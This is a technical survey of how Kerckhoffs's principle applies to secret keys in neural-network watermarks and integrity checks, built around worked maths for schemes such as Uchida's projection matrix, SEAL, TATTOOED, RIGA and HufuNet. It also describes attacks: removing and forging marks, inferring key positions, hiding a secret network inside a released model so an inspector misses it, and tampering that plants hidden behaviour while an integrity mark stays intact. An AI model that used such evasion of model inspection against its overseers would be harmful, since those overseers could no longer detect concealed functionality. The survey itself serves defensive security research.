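# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret keys in neural network watermarks and integrity checks

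## What Kerckhoffs's principle demands of a protected model

Kerckhoffs's principle says that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except a key becomes public. The rule comes from nineteenth-century military ciphers, and cryptographers still treat it as basic. Since 2017 researchers have built keyed protections for trained neural networks, whose owners may want to prove that a copy is theirs or detect tampering. Many of these schemes hide a mark in the network and publish the method, so their security rests on secret parameters such as a matrix, a set of positions or a permutation. The natural comparison with a cipher is loose, because a thief who copies a marked network can use it and change any of its weights, while an enemy who intercepts an enciphered message cannot read it.

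### The principle and the reasons for it

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use over the telegraph. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and that the enemy may get hold of it without harm. He allowed a secret key but objected to secret tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, because once enough officers carried them, the enemy could capture a set in any engagement. He wanted the ministry of war to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighbouring countries were free to copy.

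Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents could remember the key without notes and change it when they liked. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, reads the second and third requirements together as a general rule that a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace, because any secret is a possible point of failure. But Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change keys a deceptive advantage as well as an essential one, since commanders in a long campaign could not count on being able to use it.

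Claude Shannon gave the principle its other well-known form, "the enemy knows the system being used", in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Shannon defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key. He assumed the enemy knows the whole family and how likely each key is, but not which key the sender picked. A system with only one possible key therefore has no secrecy. Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know what kind of cipher they face, and answered that this ignorance can be counted as part of the key. If the codebreaker is unsure which of three types of cipher is in use, the type becomes an extra component of the key, which adds at most 1.6 bits. He also considered the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run because people eventually find out how a system works.

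Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* (2023) gives practical reasons to rely on a replaceable key rather than a hidden design. A random string of 100 bits is easy to store and share. A program is thousands of times larger, insiders can leak it, and anyone who has the software can reverse-engineer it. Users can replace a leaked key more easily than they can invent and install a new design. A company can also give all its employees the same program and each pair a different key. Publishing the design lets outside experts try to break it, and people trust a cipher mostly because such attempts have failed for many years.

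The opposite policy is called security through obscurity. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, concede that it has some value, because an attacker who does not know how a well-built system works must first find out. They object to obscurity as the main protection because it gives a false sense of security and tends to weaken designs over time.

### Models, marks and checks

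A neural network turns inputs into outputs using many numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, distinguishes two kinds of access to a model. White-box access means having the model and all its weights, though not necessarily the training data. With black-box access, a person can only send inputs through an interface and see the outputs. Anyone who downloads a model with open weights has white-box access, as does a thief who copies the file from a server.

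A weight watermark is an ownership mark, usually a string of bits, that the owner writes into a model's weights and later reads with a key. In the first explicit scheme, from 2017, the key is a secret matrix that the owner uses to project the weights. According to *Watermarks for Embeddings-as-a-Service Large Language Models* (2025), the purpose is to trace copies that someone with direct access has passed on without permission. The owner needs the suspect's weights to read the mark, and Boenisch doubts that owners will often get them. Other schemes therefore use a trigger set, a collection of inputs that the owner has trained the model to answer in unusual ways. The owner can test these inputs through an interface. An output watermark is in the text or images that a model generates. This is a different technology, but some of the clearest recent work on what a key protects is about output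 watermarks.

Integrity checks serve to establish whether the weights are still the ones the owner released. A fragile watermark does this by breaking when someone changes the model. Keyed memory checks do it by recomputing short sums over the weights while the model runs. (Boenisch uses "integrity" for something else, a low rate of false accusations.)

Cryptography already has standard tools for neighbouring jobs, and Cox, Doërr and Furon (2006), in *Watermarking Is Not Cryptography*, describe the main ones:

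- A hash function condenses data of any length into a short digest. Changing one bit of the data changes the digest drastically, and nobody can feasibly construct data to fit a given digest.
- A message authentication code is a short tag computed from the data together with a secret key. Anyone can recompute a plain hash after tampering, but without the key an attacker cannot produce the right tag for altered data.
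- A digital signature is a tag that its maker produces with a private key and anybody can check with the matching public key, so the checker holds no secret.

Ownership disputes also call for commitments. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it, and its maker can open it later to show that the value has not changed. Boenisch describes a trigger-set scheme by Adi and colleagues (2018) in which the owner commits to the trigger images and their labels before embedding them, then proves ownership by opening some of the commitments.

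### What the attacker wants

Kerckhoffs and Shannon wrote about ciphers, where the attacker mainly wants to read the message. Shannon set aside systems that hide the existence of a message, such as invisible ink, as "primarily a psychological problem". A hidden mark in a model has much in common with invisible ink, and its attacker may not care what message it carries.

A thief may only want to detect the watermark. Boenisch ranks detection as the weakest attack because it leaves the watermark in place, but a thief who knows that a watermark exists, or where it is, can plan the next step. More often, the thief wants to remove it by changing the model so that the watermark can no longer be read but the model stays useful. A rival claimant wants to forge a watermark by producing a key and message that make a false claim of ownership pass. Forgery may leave the real owner's watermark intact,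 but a court then has two claims and no way to choose between them. *RIGA* (2019), which presents a white-box watermarking scheme, distinguishes several dangers, including a key that extracts a chosen message from any network and the reproduction of the owner's key for a marked model.

Unlike a thief, who wants to destroy the model's mark, a tamperer needs the integrity mark to stay intact while he alters the model, perhaps to plant a hidden behaviour.

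The same key can be effective against one of these aims and useless against another. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) describes a watermark for chip layouts in which the eligible places and the procedures are public. A standard keyed function picks the places that carry the mark, so an attacker without the key cannot work out which they are. The attacker can still disturb a large share of all the eligible places, or guess at the marked ones from their visible features. The key prevents a small, precise edit, but the owner is safe only if a broad edit spoils the chip. For a neural network, then, the damage done by changing many weights at once matters as much as the size of the key.

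An attacker can forge a watermark without learning the key. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) describes an attacker on text watermarks who collects marked texts and notes which words appear in each context more often than in ordinary writing. The key favours these words, so the attacker can imitate the watermark by favouring them too. The study scores forging and erasing separately and rates each watermark by the worse of the two results. The same rule would be sensible for weight watermarks, whose designers often report only removal results.

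### What the attacker knows

Three levels of attacker knowledge are enough for most purposes. An ignorant attacker does not know the method but may suspect that there is a mark. An informed attacker knows the method and its public settings but not the key. A key-holding attacker also knows the key. These levels are separate from access to the model, so any of the three attackers may have the complete weights.

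*Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares an ignorant attacker with an informed one. Both have the stolen model and half of a test set. The informed attacker also knows the procedure that generates the trigger images, but lacks the source images, the trigger set and the training data. Kerckhoffs's principle makes the informed attacker the baseline, so a scheme that has withstood only the ignorant one has not been shown to be secure once its design is published. Recent work on output watermarks mostly accepts this. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* calls the informed attacker "not a pessimistic assumption", a slightly firmer position than Shannon's. A survey of image watermarks, *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), says a design violates the principle if it relies on hiding its pattern or embedding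 process instead of a key, because anyone who learns the pipeline can then trivially detect, forge and remove the watermark.

An attacker who knows only part of the key falls between the informed attacker and the key-holding one. *MeMark* (2026), a watermark for spiking neural networks (whose units communicate in pulses), stores its bits at secret coordinates of the network's internal state. In one experiment, the attacker learned some of the coordinates and their bits, and trained each of those states towards the opposite value for 250 steps. He could flip every bit he knew about, but the undisclosed bits all still read correctly at every exposure rate tested, so exposing part of a key made up of separate locations need not compromise the rest.

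### Three questions about a claimed secret

A secret key must have too many possible values for an attacker to try them all. A cipher that shifts each letter by a fixed number of places has only 26 keys, so anyone can try every one. Katz and Lindell call for at least 2⁶⁰ or 2⁷⁰. A large number of keys is necessary but not sufficient. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 2⁸⁸ keys, but an attacker can break it using letter frequencies, and Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of intercepted text are enough to determine a single solution.

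Watermarks have a further difficulty, because a nearly correct key may work. Cox and colleagues consider a mark made of a secret sequence of n plus and minus ones spread over an image. An attacker whose guess has a correlation of 0.4 with the true sequence can remove the mark and keep the image looking good. Finding such a guess takes a search of about 0.12n bits, so a sequence of 256 values gives roughly 31 bits of protection, where a cipher key of that length would give 256. *Key Length Estimation of Zero-Bit Watermarking Schemes* (Bas and Furon, 2012) defines the effective key length as −log₂ P, where P is the probability that a random key works as well as the real one. For one simple scheme, half of all random keys work, so the effective length is one bit. For the watermark in an international image-marking contest, the estimate based on geometry was more than 1,050 bits, but the program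 generated everything from a 128-bit seed, so the true figure was 128. These figures assume that the attacker has seen no marked examples. In Bas and Furon's simulations of two embedding methods, including the one used in the contest, a dozen or so marked examples greatly reduced the effective length.

If a cipher key is exposed, its users can encrypt the next message under a new one, but the owner of a released model cannot recall the existing copies, which still carry the old mark. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Secure Seed-Based Multi-bit Watermarking for Diffusion Models from First Principles*, find a similar obstacle for a service that marks each generated image with its user's identifier. If the service has used several keys, it cannot tell which one to trust when it finds an image of unknown origin, so in their setting the key never changes. Kerckhoffs's doubts about changing keys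 in mid-campaign apply more strongly to both cases than they did to armies.

An attack can succeed without the secret key, as an example from Gesny and Giboulot shows. An image generator of the type they study starts from a random seed, and two published schemes encrypt the user's identifier and write the encrypted bits into the signs of the seed's numbers. Eve, who knows everything but the key, takes some of Camille's images and runs the generator backwards to recover their seeds. She copies the signs, draws a new seed that has them, and generates a new picture, which the detector attributes to Camille. A longer key would not prevent this, because Eve only has to copy the encrypted bits, not decrypt them.

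*Pin It on Anyone* (2026) describes a similar attack on text watermarks that carry an account identifier. The attacker controls accounts whose identifiers he knows and reads the model's word probabilities for each. The paper's proposed remedies are hiding the identifiers, withholding the probabilities, or using a separate labelling key for each account. Being able to submit objects to a detector and see its verdicts can be just as useful to an attacker. According to a 2006 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, researchers had used detectors this way against two music-protection schemes. The post added that someone who owns a device containing a detector can also take it apart to learn where the detector checks for the mark.

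Somebody who holds the weights may be able to remove a watermark without the key. Boenisch's list of general removal methods includes further training on new data, pruning redundant weights, rounding, and distillation into a smaller model. None of these methods uses the key, though not all of them work against every scheme.

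## Weight watermarks read through a secret projection

*A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) describes the main purpose of a watermarking key as secrecy, meaning that nobody without the key should be able to recover the mark. Many weight watermarks build on the projection scheme for image classifiers in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (Uchida, Nagai and colleagues, 2017).

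### The 2017 scheme

The owner first picks a convolutional layer, which applies many small filters to an image. The filters all have the same shape, so the owner can average them position by position and list the averages as a vector, w. The average doesn't depend on the order of the filters, which anyone can change without affecting the network's output by rearranging the next layer to match. Reordering the previous layer still shuffles the entries of w. In the main experiment, the layer had 64 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 weights each, so averaging reduced 36,864 weights to 576 numbers.

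The key is a matrix K with one row for each entry of w and one column for each bit of the message. (Uchida's team wrote it as X, with rows and columns swapped.) To read a bit, the owner multiplies each entry of w by the matching entry in that bit's column and adds up the products. This sum is the projection of w onto the column. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose w = (0.2, −0.1, 0.4, 0.1) and the key has two columns, (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, 1). The projections are:

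- 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.2, which gives the bit 0
- 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8, which gives the bit 1

Other columns would give other bits from the same four weights.

To write a message, the owner changes how the network trains. Training reduces a loss, a number that measures the network's errors, and the scheme adds a second term to it:

E(w) = E₀(w) + λE_R(w)

E_R(w) = −Σⱼ [bⱼ log yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) log(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wᵢKᵢⱼ)

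Here E₀ is the loss on the network's ordinary task, b is the owner's message, and λ sets the strength of the second term (0.01 in the experiments). The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns each projection into a value between 0 and 1. The second term is small when each value is close to the corresponding bit of b.

Suppose the owner in the example wants the message 1, 1. The values of y are 0.45 and 0.69, so the first bit is wrong. One training step on E_R alone, with a step size of 0.1, moves w to about (0.286, −0.076, 0.376, 0.186). The projections become 0.02 and 0.92, so both bits are 1, and no weight moves by more than 0.09.

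Bellafqira and Coatrieux (2022) point out in *DICTION* that this amounts to training a very simple classifier. The columns of K are the training examples, the message bits are their labels, and the protected model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. This helps to explain the limit on message length. If the message has more bits than w has entries, training has more conditions to meet than numbers to adjust. Uchida and colleagues found that either the added loss or the network's error increased in this case.

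Embedding a 256-bit watermark during training barely changed the test error, which was 7.97% with the watermark and 8.04% without it. Editing the averaged weights after training instead had raised the error to 10.57% by the time every bit read correctly. A large network has many sets of weights that do its task about equally well, and training can find one that also encodes the watermark.

For the 256-bit mark, K has 256 × 576 = 147,456 entries, four times the number of weights in the layer. An owner could generate the entries from a short seed, and the seed would then be the secret. Later papers, including *Digital Watermarking for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) and *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020), used the matrix in the same way. The message need not be secret, and in the 2017 experiments it was a row of ones.

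Bellafqira and Coatrieux divide the key into a part that selects what to read from the model and a part that projects what was read. In the 2017 scheme, the first part is the choice of layer. In a network with 50 layers, that choice adds fewer than six bits of secrecy, so an attacker can try every layer, and nearly all the protection comes from the projection matrix.

### The chance of a false match

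An ownership claim is only persuasive if unrelated models rarely give the owner's message. Suppose the owner draws the entries of K at random from a bell curve centred on zero, as the 2017 scheme does, and applies the key to somebody else's model. Each column is as likely as the same column with every sign reversed, which would flip the bit. Each bit is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the weights are, and the bits are independent because the columns are. The chance of matching all n bits is 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in four for the two-bit example and about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ for 64 bits. When Uchida and colleagues read an unmarked network, 53.1% of the bits were wrong. Chance gives 50% on average, with a typical deviation of about 3 percentage points for 256 bits.

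Owners usually have to tolerate some wrong bits, because a thief may have altered the model. If the owner accepts up to t wrong bits in an n-bit message, the chance of a false match is the number of messages within t errors of the right one, divided by 2ⁿ. For 64 bits and up to six errors, that is about 83 million divided by 2⁶⁴, or one in 220 billion. The tolerance reduces the effective length from 64 bits to about 38, which is still enough to check a million models with little risk of a false accusation.

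All of this assumes that the claimant fixed the key and the message without looking at the suspect model. Someone who chooses the key afterwards can fit one to almost any model and use it to make a false claim.

### Projecting something other than the weights

*SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea to large language models. The owner picks facts that the model already completes with high confidence, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and assigns one bit of the message to each. For each fact, the owner draws two random perpendicular directions, one for 0 and one for 1, in the space of the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next). The owner then makes a targeted edit to the weights that turns the hidden state at the word "Paris" towards the direction for the assigned bit, with an extra term in the optimisation to preserve the answer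 "France".

To read the bit, the owner runs the model on the fact and checks which of the two directions is closer to the hidden state, which is equivalent to taking the sign of the hidden state's projection onto the difference between the directions. This is the 2017 rule with a hidden state in place of the averaged weights and a different input for each bit.

Dai and colleagues specify that the algorithms for embedding and verification are public, including the loss functions. The secret key consists of the chosen facts and all the directions. If the owner can only query a suspect model through an interface, the key also includes a set of indicator words and some reference facts.

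The layers that carry the mark are neither clearly secret nor clearly public. The paper assumes that ordinary attackers don't know which layers these are, because developers rarely disclose such details and guessing is impractical. By Kerckhoffs's standard that is a weak argument, since a model with 32 layers has only 32 single layers to try. The paper also tests an attacker who knows the layers and trains only those further. The owner could still read every bit with access to the weights, and at most 3.1% of the bits were wrong when read through the interface. But this attacker used only ordinary further training, which is a mild use of that knowledge.

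The paper recommends claiming ownership only on an exact match, which for 64 bits gives a false-match rate of 2⁻⁶⁴. This rule is slightly too strict. When the owner read five fine-tuned models through the interface, the readings from three had one wrong bit each, so the owner could not have claimed those models under this rule. Allowing one wrong bit raises the false-match rate 65-fold, to about 2⁻⁵⁸, which is still negligible.

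A different projection comes from radio engineering, where a sender can spread a weak signal over a wide band using a code that the receiver also has. Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues (2022), in *TATTOOED*, start from a fully trained model with weights W_T. For each message bit a generator produces a code c, a random list of +1s and −1s as long as the list of weights. The owner multiplies each code by its bit (+1 or −1) and by a small strength γ, and adds the results to the weights without any retraining:

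W = W_T + γ(b₁c₁ + b₂c₂ + … + b_P c_P)

To read a bit, the owner subtracts W_T from the suspect weights and projects the difference onto that bit's code. With R weights, the bit's own code contributes γR, while the other codes largely cancel, leaving interference of roughly γ√(PR). In the experiments, error correction and a 200-bit preamble for measuring noise lengthen the 152-bit text message to 504 bits. With a million weights, the signal would then be about 45 times the typical interference. The owner accepts the mark if at least 90% of the message bits are correct.

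A 512-bit key seeds both the codes and the error correction. The paper treats it as the only key and lists W_T, the original weights, as data for the verification program. But a thief who obtained W_T would have the model without the watermark, so the owner must guard W_T at least as carefully as the key. The scheme marks the model after training, so there is an unmarked original to compare with when reading the mark. Li and colleagues had thought such a comparison made no sense for neural networks, since training and marking normally happen together.

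*RIGA* goes further from the 2017 design and replaces the matrix with a small neural network of three layers. This reading network takes the weights of the chosen layer as input and outputs the message. The owner trains it alongside the protected model in alternating steps:

- One step adjusts the reading network so that it outputs the owner's message for the marked weights and random messages for the weights of unmarked models. The experiments used 500 unmarked models for each task.
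- The other step adjusts the protected model so that it still performs its task and its weights produce the message. A further network helps to disguise the mark's statistical traces.

A reading network can carry much longer messages than a matrix, including a colour image of 128 × 128 pixels, and the paper argues that it is harder to guess. The key is the choice of layer and the reading network's weights. The overwriting tests come close to following Kerckhoffs's principle, because the attacker knows the layer and the original training data and lacks only the reading network's weights.

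Capacity is higher, but the coin-toss calculation no longer holds because the key is now learned in training together with the message. If training rewarded only the right answer on the marked model, the reading network could ignore its input and output the owner's message for every model. The random messages are meant to prevent this, but how well they do so has to be tested, and an owner would want to measure the false-match rate on unmarked models that were not used in training.

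### Keeping the positions secret

The owner can also hide where the mark is. Uchida and colleagues tried a matrix with a single 1 for each bit and zeros elsewhere, so that each bit depends on one entry of w. It did worse than the random matrix, with a test error of 8.21%, and left a visible bump in the distribution of the layer's weights.

Later designs set the marked weights before training and let the rest of the network adapt. In *Robust DNN Watermarking via Fixed Embedding Weights with Optimized Distribution* (2022), Tondi, Costanzo and Barni spread the message over fixed weights whose positions depend on a secret key. *WaterMAS* (2024) describes an earlier scheme that stores an image's pixel values in randomly selected weights and freezes them. The key records which weight holds each pixel. There are roughly 2²²⁰⁰ ways to choose 256 positions among 36,864 weights, so nobody will guess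 them all, but a random change to a tenth of the weights will still hit about a tenth of the positions, whatever the key.

Yao, Song and Jin (2025), in *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, derive the positions and the message from the same secret. Their scheme, NeuralMark, hashes a random key matrix K to produce the message. The owner repeats the message bits along the full list of weights and keeps only the weights paired with a 1. Each further round filters the remaining weights in the same way. In the paper's example, 16 weights become eight and then four. The owner averages the surviving weights in groups and projects the averages with K, as in the 2017 scheme. An owner cannot choose the message freely, which makes false keys harder to construct. But anyone who learns K has the message, the positions and the projection.

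*HufuNet* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2021) hides part of a working image classifier in the protected model, whereas other schemes hide a string of bits. The owner trains this small classifier on public pictures of clothing, where it reaches 92.32% accuracy. The owner keeps its final layer and embeds the rest in the protected model one kernel (a 3 × 3 block of filter weights) at a time. A message authentication code, computed with a secret key from the kernel's values and its number, determines where each kernel goes. If that place is taken, the kernel goes in the next free one. The owner then trains the protected model with the embedded kernels frozen.

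In a dispute, the owner recomputes the watermark's locations from a stored copy of the kernels, extracts the suspect model's values there, and joins them to the private final layer. The owner then tests the reassembled classifier on a public set of images. The claim succeeds if accuracy has dropped by less than 15% of its original value. On models that never carried the mark, the reassembled classifier scored between 9% and 15%, roughly what guessing achieves with ten classes. These scores are far below what a claim requires, but they come from only ten unmarked models and give no figure comparable to 2⁻⁶⁴.

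Lv and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle and assume that attackers know both algorithms. They also want the training and test pictures standardised so that a forger cannot choose a set that suits him. Besides the authentication key, the owner needs the private final layer and the stored kernels, so these are part of the secret too.

### What is public and what is secret

The same division that the language-model scheme states explicitly can be applied to the others:

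| Scheme | Public | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Projection matrix (2017) | Averaging, reading rule and loss | The matrix, or the seed that generates it |
| Directions in hidden states | Editing and verification procedures | Facts and directions; for interface checks, also indicator words and reference facts |
| Spreading codes | Marking and reading procedures | 512-bit key and, in practice, the unmarked weights |
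| Trained reading network | Training method and, in the strictest tests, the layer and training data | The reading network's weights |
| Hashed positions | Hash function, filtering and loss | The key matrix |
| Split classifier | Both algorithms, training pictures and test pictures | Authentication key, final layer and stored copy of the kernels |

A random matrix can come close to the portable key that Kerckhoffs wanted, because its owner can rebuild it from a short seed. A short seed can't replace a trained reading network, the private layer of a split classifier or a complete copy of the unmarked weights, because these are products of training. Their owner has to store them safely for as long as anyone might dispute the model.

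## What the weights reveal about the key

An informed attacker who holds a marked model has every weight that the key helped to shape. Even if he cannot work out the key, he may be able to detect the mark and then look for the weights that carry it.

### Telling a marked model from an unmarked one

Wang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Attacks on Digital Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, showed that the 2017 projection scheme visibly changes the distribution of weights in the marked layer. Anyone who plots the weights can see it. The cause is the extra term in the loss. At each training step, that term moves the averaged weights w by a multiple of

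Σⱼ (bⱼ − yⱼ)Kⱼ

where Kⱼ is the key's column for bit j. The difference bⱼ − yⱼ shrinks but never reaches zero, so the push continues even after every bit reads correctly. With 256 columns, each entry of w receives a sum of 256 random numbers, some positive and some negative. Such sums follow a bell curve, and adding them to the weights spreads the weights out. The key determines which weights go up and which go down, but any other key would widen the distribution by about as much. A longer key therefore does nothing to hide the widening.

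Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a more rigorous test called property inference. The attacker trains many models, watermarks half of them, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their weights. This is easy when the watermarking method is published, because he can embed marks with his own random keys. The classifier learns whatever marks made with different keys have in common.

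Wang and Kerschbaum ran this attack in *RIGA*, giving the attacker the training data, the exact architecture and the marked layer. For each scheme, they trained 1,024 marked and 1,024 unmarked models to recognise handwritten digits, and tested the classifier on 100 more of each. The classifier soon exceeded 95% accuracy for the projection scheme, for *RIGA* without its disguise, and for DeepSigns, which writes its message into a network's responses to secret inputs. DeepSigns disturbed the weight distribution least, but still left a pattern the classifier could detect.

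The disguise in *RIGA* is a form of adversarial training. A detector network learns to distinguish the protected model's weights from those of unmarked models, while the protected model learns to fool it. The detector receives the weights sorted by size, since the order of neurons is arbitrary. The full loss for the protected model is

E₀ + 0.01 E_wm + 0.1 E_det

where E_wm measures errors in the watermark and E_det measures how easily the detector recognises the marked weights. With this term added, the attacking classifier rarely scored above 60% on any of the three schemes, where guessing would give 50%.

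That is a large improvement, but it falls short of cryptographic undetectability. On 200 test models, guessing scores between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time, so a steady 60% would be a small but real advantage. The detectors were also simple three-layer networks, and a larger one might find patterns that these missed. On the other hand, the attacker had to train 2,048 models. That is practical for a digit recogniser but not for a large language model, unless the owner marks the model with brief further training that the attacker can repeat on a public model.

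*RIGA* treats concealing the watermark as useful but not strictly necessary, since the main benefit is to discourage thieves from trying to remove it. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, an owner can't rely on this deterrent, because a thief who has read about watermarks may assume that every valuable model has one.

### Hiding a whole network

*On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (Guo, Wu and Weinberger, 2020) sets a stricter test. In its scenario, an industrial spy smuggles out a company's secret model by hiding it inside a harmless one that the company plans to release. An inspector who checks the harmless model before release has all its weights, knows which secret task to look for, and knows the algorithms for hiding and extracting the second network, but does not have the key.

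This rules out the obvious trick of compressing the secret network and writing it into the lowest bits of the weights. A weight usually takes up 32 bits, and the last few hardly affect its value, so the spy could store data there. But reading those bits takes no key, so an inspector who knows the method can copy them out and recover the secret network. If the spy encrypted the data first, the inspector could no longer read it, but he would still know where it was. He could overwrite the lowest bits of every weight and destroy the message with almost no harm to the model.

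Guo and colleagues instead use every weight for two tasks. The key seeds a pseudorandom permutation of the weights in each layer. The network performs the public task with the weights in their original order and the secret task with them shuffled. For example, if a layer has the weights (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and the permutation takes the third, first, fourth and second in turn, the secret network uses (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2). Any change that training on the secret task makes to the first of these is applied to the third original weight. Each training step applies the sum of the changes from both tasks.

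The two jobs interfere little with each other. A 50-layer image classifier trained on four tasks at once, with a different permutation for each, scored 93.83% on a standard set of everyday images, compared with 94.45% for a network trained on that set alone. Scores on the other three tasks each fell by a quarter of a percentage point or less.

They also proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any permutation of a network brings its error on the secret task below a given threshold. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem efficiently. But this result concerns the hardest cases, so it does not show that the networks people train in practice are hard to inspect. Proofs that no efficient attacker can detect a hidden change need stronger assumptions.

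The inspector also doesn't need to search all permutations, because the key determines the permutation. Guo and colleagues suggest that the key could be a password short enough to remember. An inspector could test each likely password by shuffling the weights and trying the result on some labelled images. At a thousand guesses a second, he would get through a billion passwords in 12 days, but he could not feasibly find a random 128-bit key this way.

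Information can also leak independently of the permutation, through the running statistics that many image classifiers store to rescale the signals between layers. These statistics differ for each ordering of the weights, so Guo and colleagues stored a separate set for every key in their experiments. An inspector who opened the file and found four sets would know that the network had extra tasks. The researchers point this out and suggest rescaling methods that store no statistics.

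### Searching for secret positions

A scheme that marks only a few weights has to keep them from standing out. *Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) sets the marked weights before training, drawing their values from a distribution that resembles the rest of the layer. In one image classifier, the measured spread was 1.3252 for the marked weights and 1.3205 for their neighbours. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, was between 0.018 and 0.09 in three settings. With a difference that small, an attacker can learn almost nothing from a single weight. The evidence adds up over many weights, but an attacker can combine it only by already knowing which weights belong together.

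*MeMark* (August 2026) tested how well an attacker could find secret positions in a spiking network, where each unit accumulates input and fires when the total passes a threshold. A watermark bit is 1 if a chosen unit is above its threshold at a chosen moment while the network processes a secret input. The attacker knew how the scheme worked but did not have the key. The attacker ranked 32,768 candidate states by how suspicious they looked, favouring those that sat far from the threshold, stayed steady across different inputs, or moved easily when the input changed. None of the first 64 candidates belonged to the key, and one of the first 512 did.

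The key used only 32 states, so a random choice would find an average of 0.06 of them among 64 candidates and 0.5 among 512. The ranking did about as well as chance. The result for the first 64 is weak evidence, because a random choice would also find none 94% of the time. The result for 512 is stronger evidence, because a ranking ten times better than chance would have found about five.

The same researchers also measured how much the input had to change to drive each state to a chosen value. This method flagged one of ten key positions, and the other nine looked much like twelve control positions. It flagged the same position in four out of five repeats, so that position probably carries a faint trace of the mark.

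An attacker who has a copy of the model from just before marking can compare it with the marked version. In another experiment, the attacker restored the 0.1% of weights that differed most. The share of wrong watermark bits rose from 11.9% to 25.0%, and the model did its normal task almost as well as before. When the attacker instead used the public model the owner had started from, the share rose only to 15.6%, because most of the largest differences came from ordinary training. Owners therefore need to guard the last unmarked copy as well as the key, even if the scheme never uses that copy for checking.

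### Keys that are nearly right

An attacker may not need the exact key, because other keys can work as well as the real one. Bas and Furon's effective key length takes all of these keys into account, so it can be far shorter than the key itself. In the 2017 scheme, a random matrix has a 2⁻⁶⁴ chance of extracting the correct 64-bit message from a given model, so the effective key length for reading that model is 64 bits, regardless of the matrix's size.

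*MeMark* also uses 64 bits in its largest test, but accepts a key if at least 51 of them match. A random key would pass with a probability of about 9.4 × 10⁻⁷, which gives an effective length of 20 bits. The researchers tried 30,000 random keys and none passed, but a test of that size cannot show that the pass rate is much below one in 10,000.

A matrix can read the right bits by chance without resembling the owner's. *RIGA* suggests that a random matrix is likely to be very similar to the real one at some bit positions, and that this helps an attacker overwrite the mark. This seems doubtful for the layer in the 2017 experiment, because two random columns of 576 entries typically have a correlation of about 0.04. Even the best match among 256 pairs would be far below the 0.4 that Cox and colleagues' attacker needed to erase an image mark.

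In the watermarking schemes Bas and Furon study, a strong mark can weaken the key. The key is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the detector accepts any image whose direction is close enough to it. Marking an image pushes it towards the key's direction. A detector with a slightly different key will miss an image that is only just inside the accepted region, but it can still accept an image near the centre even if its key points further away. The effective key length is −log₂ of the fraction of directions close enough to the key for the detector to accept the marked image.

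In the extreme case, every marked image points exactly along the key, and any key within the detector's acceptance angle will work. The fraction of keys that work then equals the false-alarm rate. If the detector wrongly accepts one unmarked image in 10,000, the effective key length is −log₂(0.0001), or about 13 bits. With a much weaker mark in the same 128-dimensional space, the effective length was over 100 bits. Generating the key from a longer random seed does not change the 13-bit figure, as Bas and Furon also stress in *Are 128 Bits Long Keys Possible in Watermarking?* A longer effective key need not reduce resistance to noise. Of the two embedding methods they compared, the one that withstood random noise better also had the longer effective key.

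Marked examples make the key easier to guess because the mark shifts them all along the same direction. The attacker estimates that direction by computing the one along which the examples vary most (the principal component). *SpreadMark* (2026), a watermark for images, may be vulnerable to this because it uses one secret set of codes for every image. The paper does not test whether an attacker could estimate the codes from many marked images, but it acknowledges that spreading the mark densely may make this easier. An attacker gets only one example if a model owner releases one model per key, but can average several if the owner uses the same matrix to put the same message into a series of models.

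Trigger-set watermarks have a similar weakness. *SEW* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a patch of 6 × 6 random coloured pixels as the key, and the marked network gives every image with that patch the same label. A thief who has the weights can start from any pattern and adjust it step by step until the network gives that label. Qiu and colleagues call the resulting pattern an approximate key. If the thief then trains the network to ignore this pattern, the network often stops responding to the owner's patch too.

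To measure how many of these exist, they add random noise to the patch until the network scores the secret label and another label equally. After ordinary marking, the network reached this point at a noise standard deviation of 0.3569. To reduce the number, they add training images with a noisy patch but the correct label, so that the network learns to respond only to close copies of the patch. This lowered the limit to 0.0364.

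The patch has 6 × 6 × 3 = 108 values, and the patches within the limit fill a ball in 108 dimensions. The new radius is 0.102 times the old one, so the new volume is 0.102¹⁰⁸, or roughly 10⁻¹⁰⁷, times the old one. This increases the effective key length by about 356 bits. The calculation assumes that the noise limit is the same in every direction and that the attacker guesses at random. A thief who follows the network's gradients does much better, so the practical gain has to be measured by experiment.

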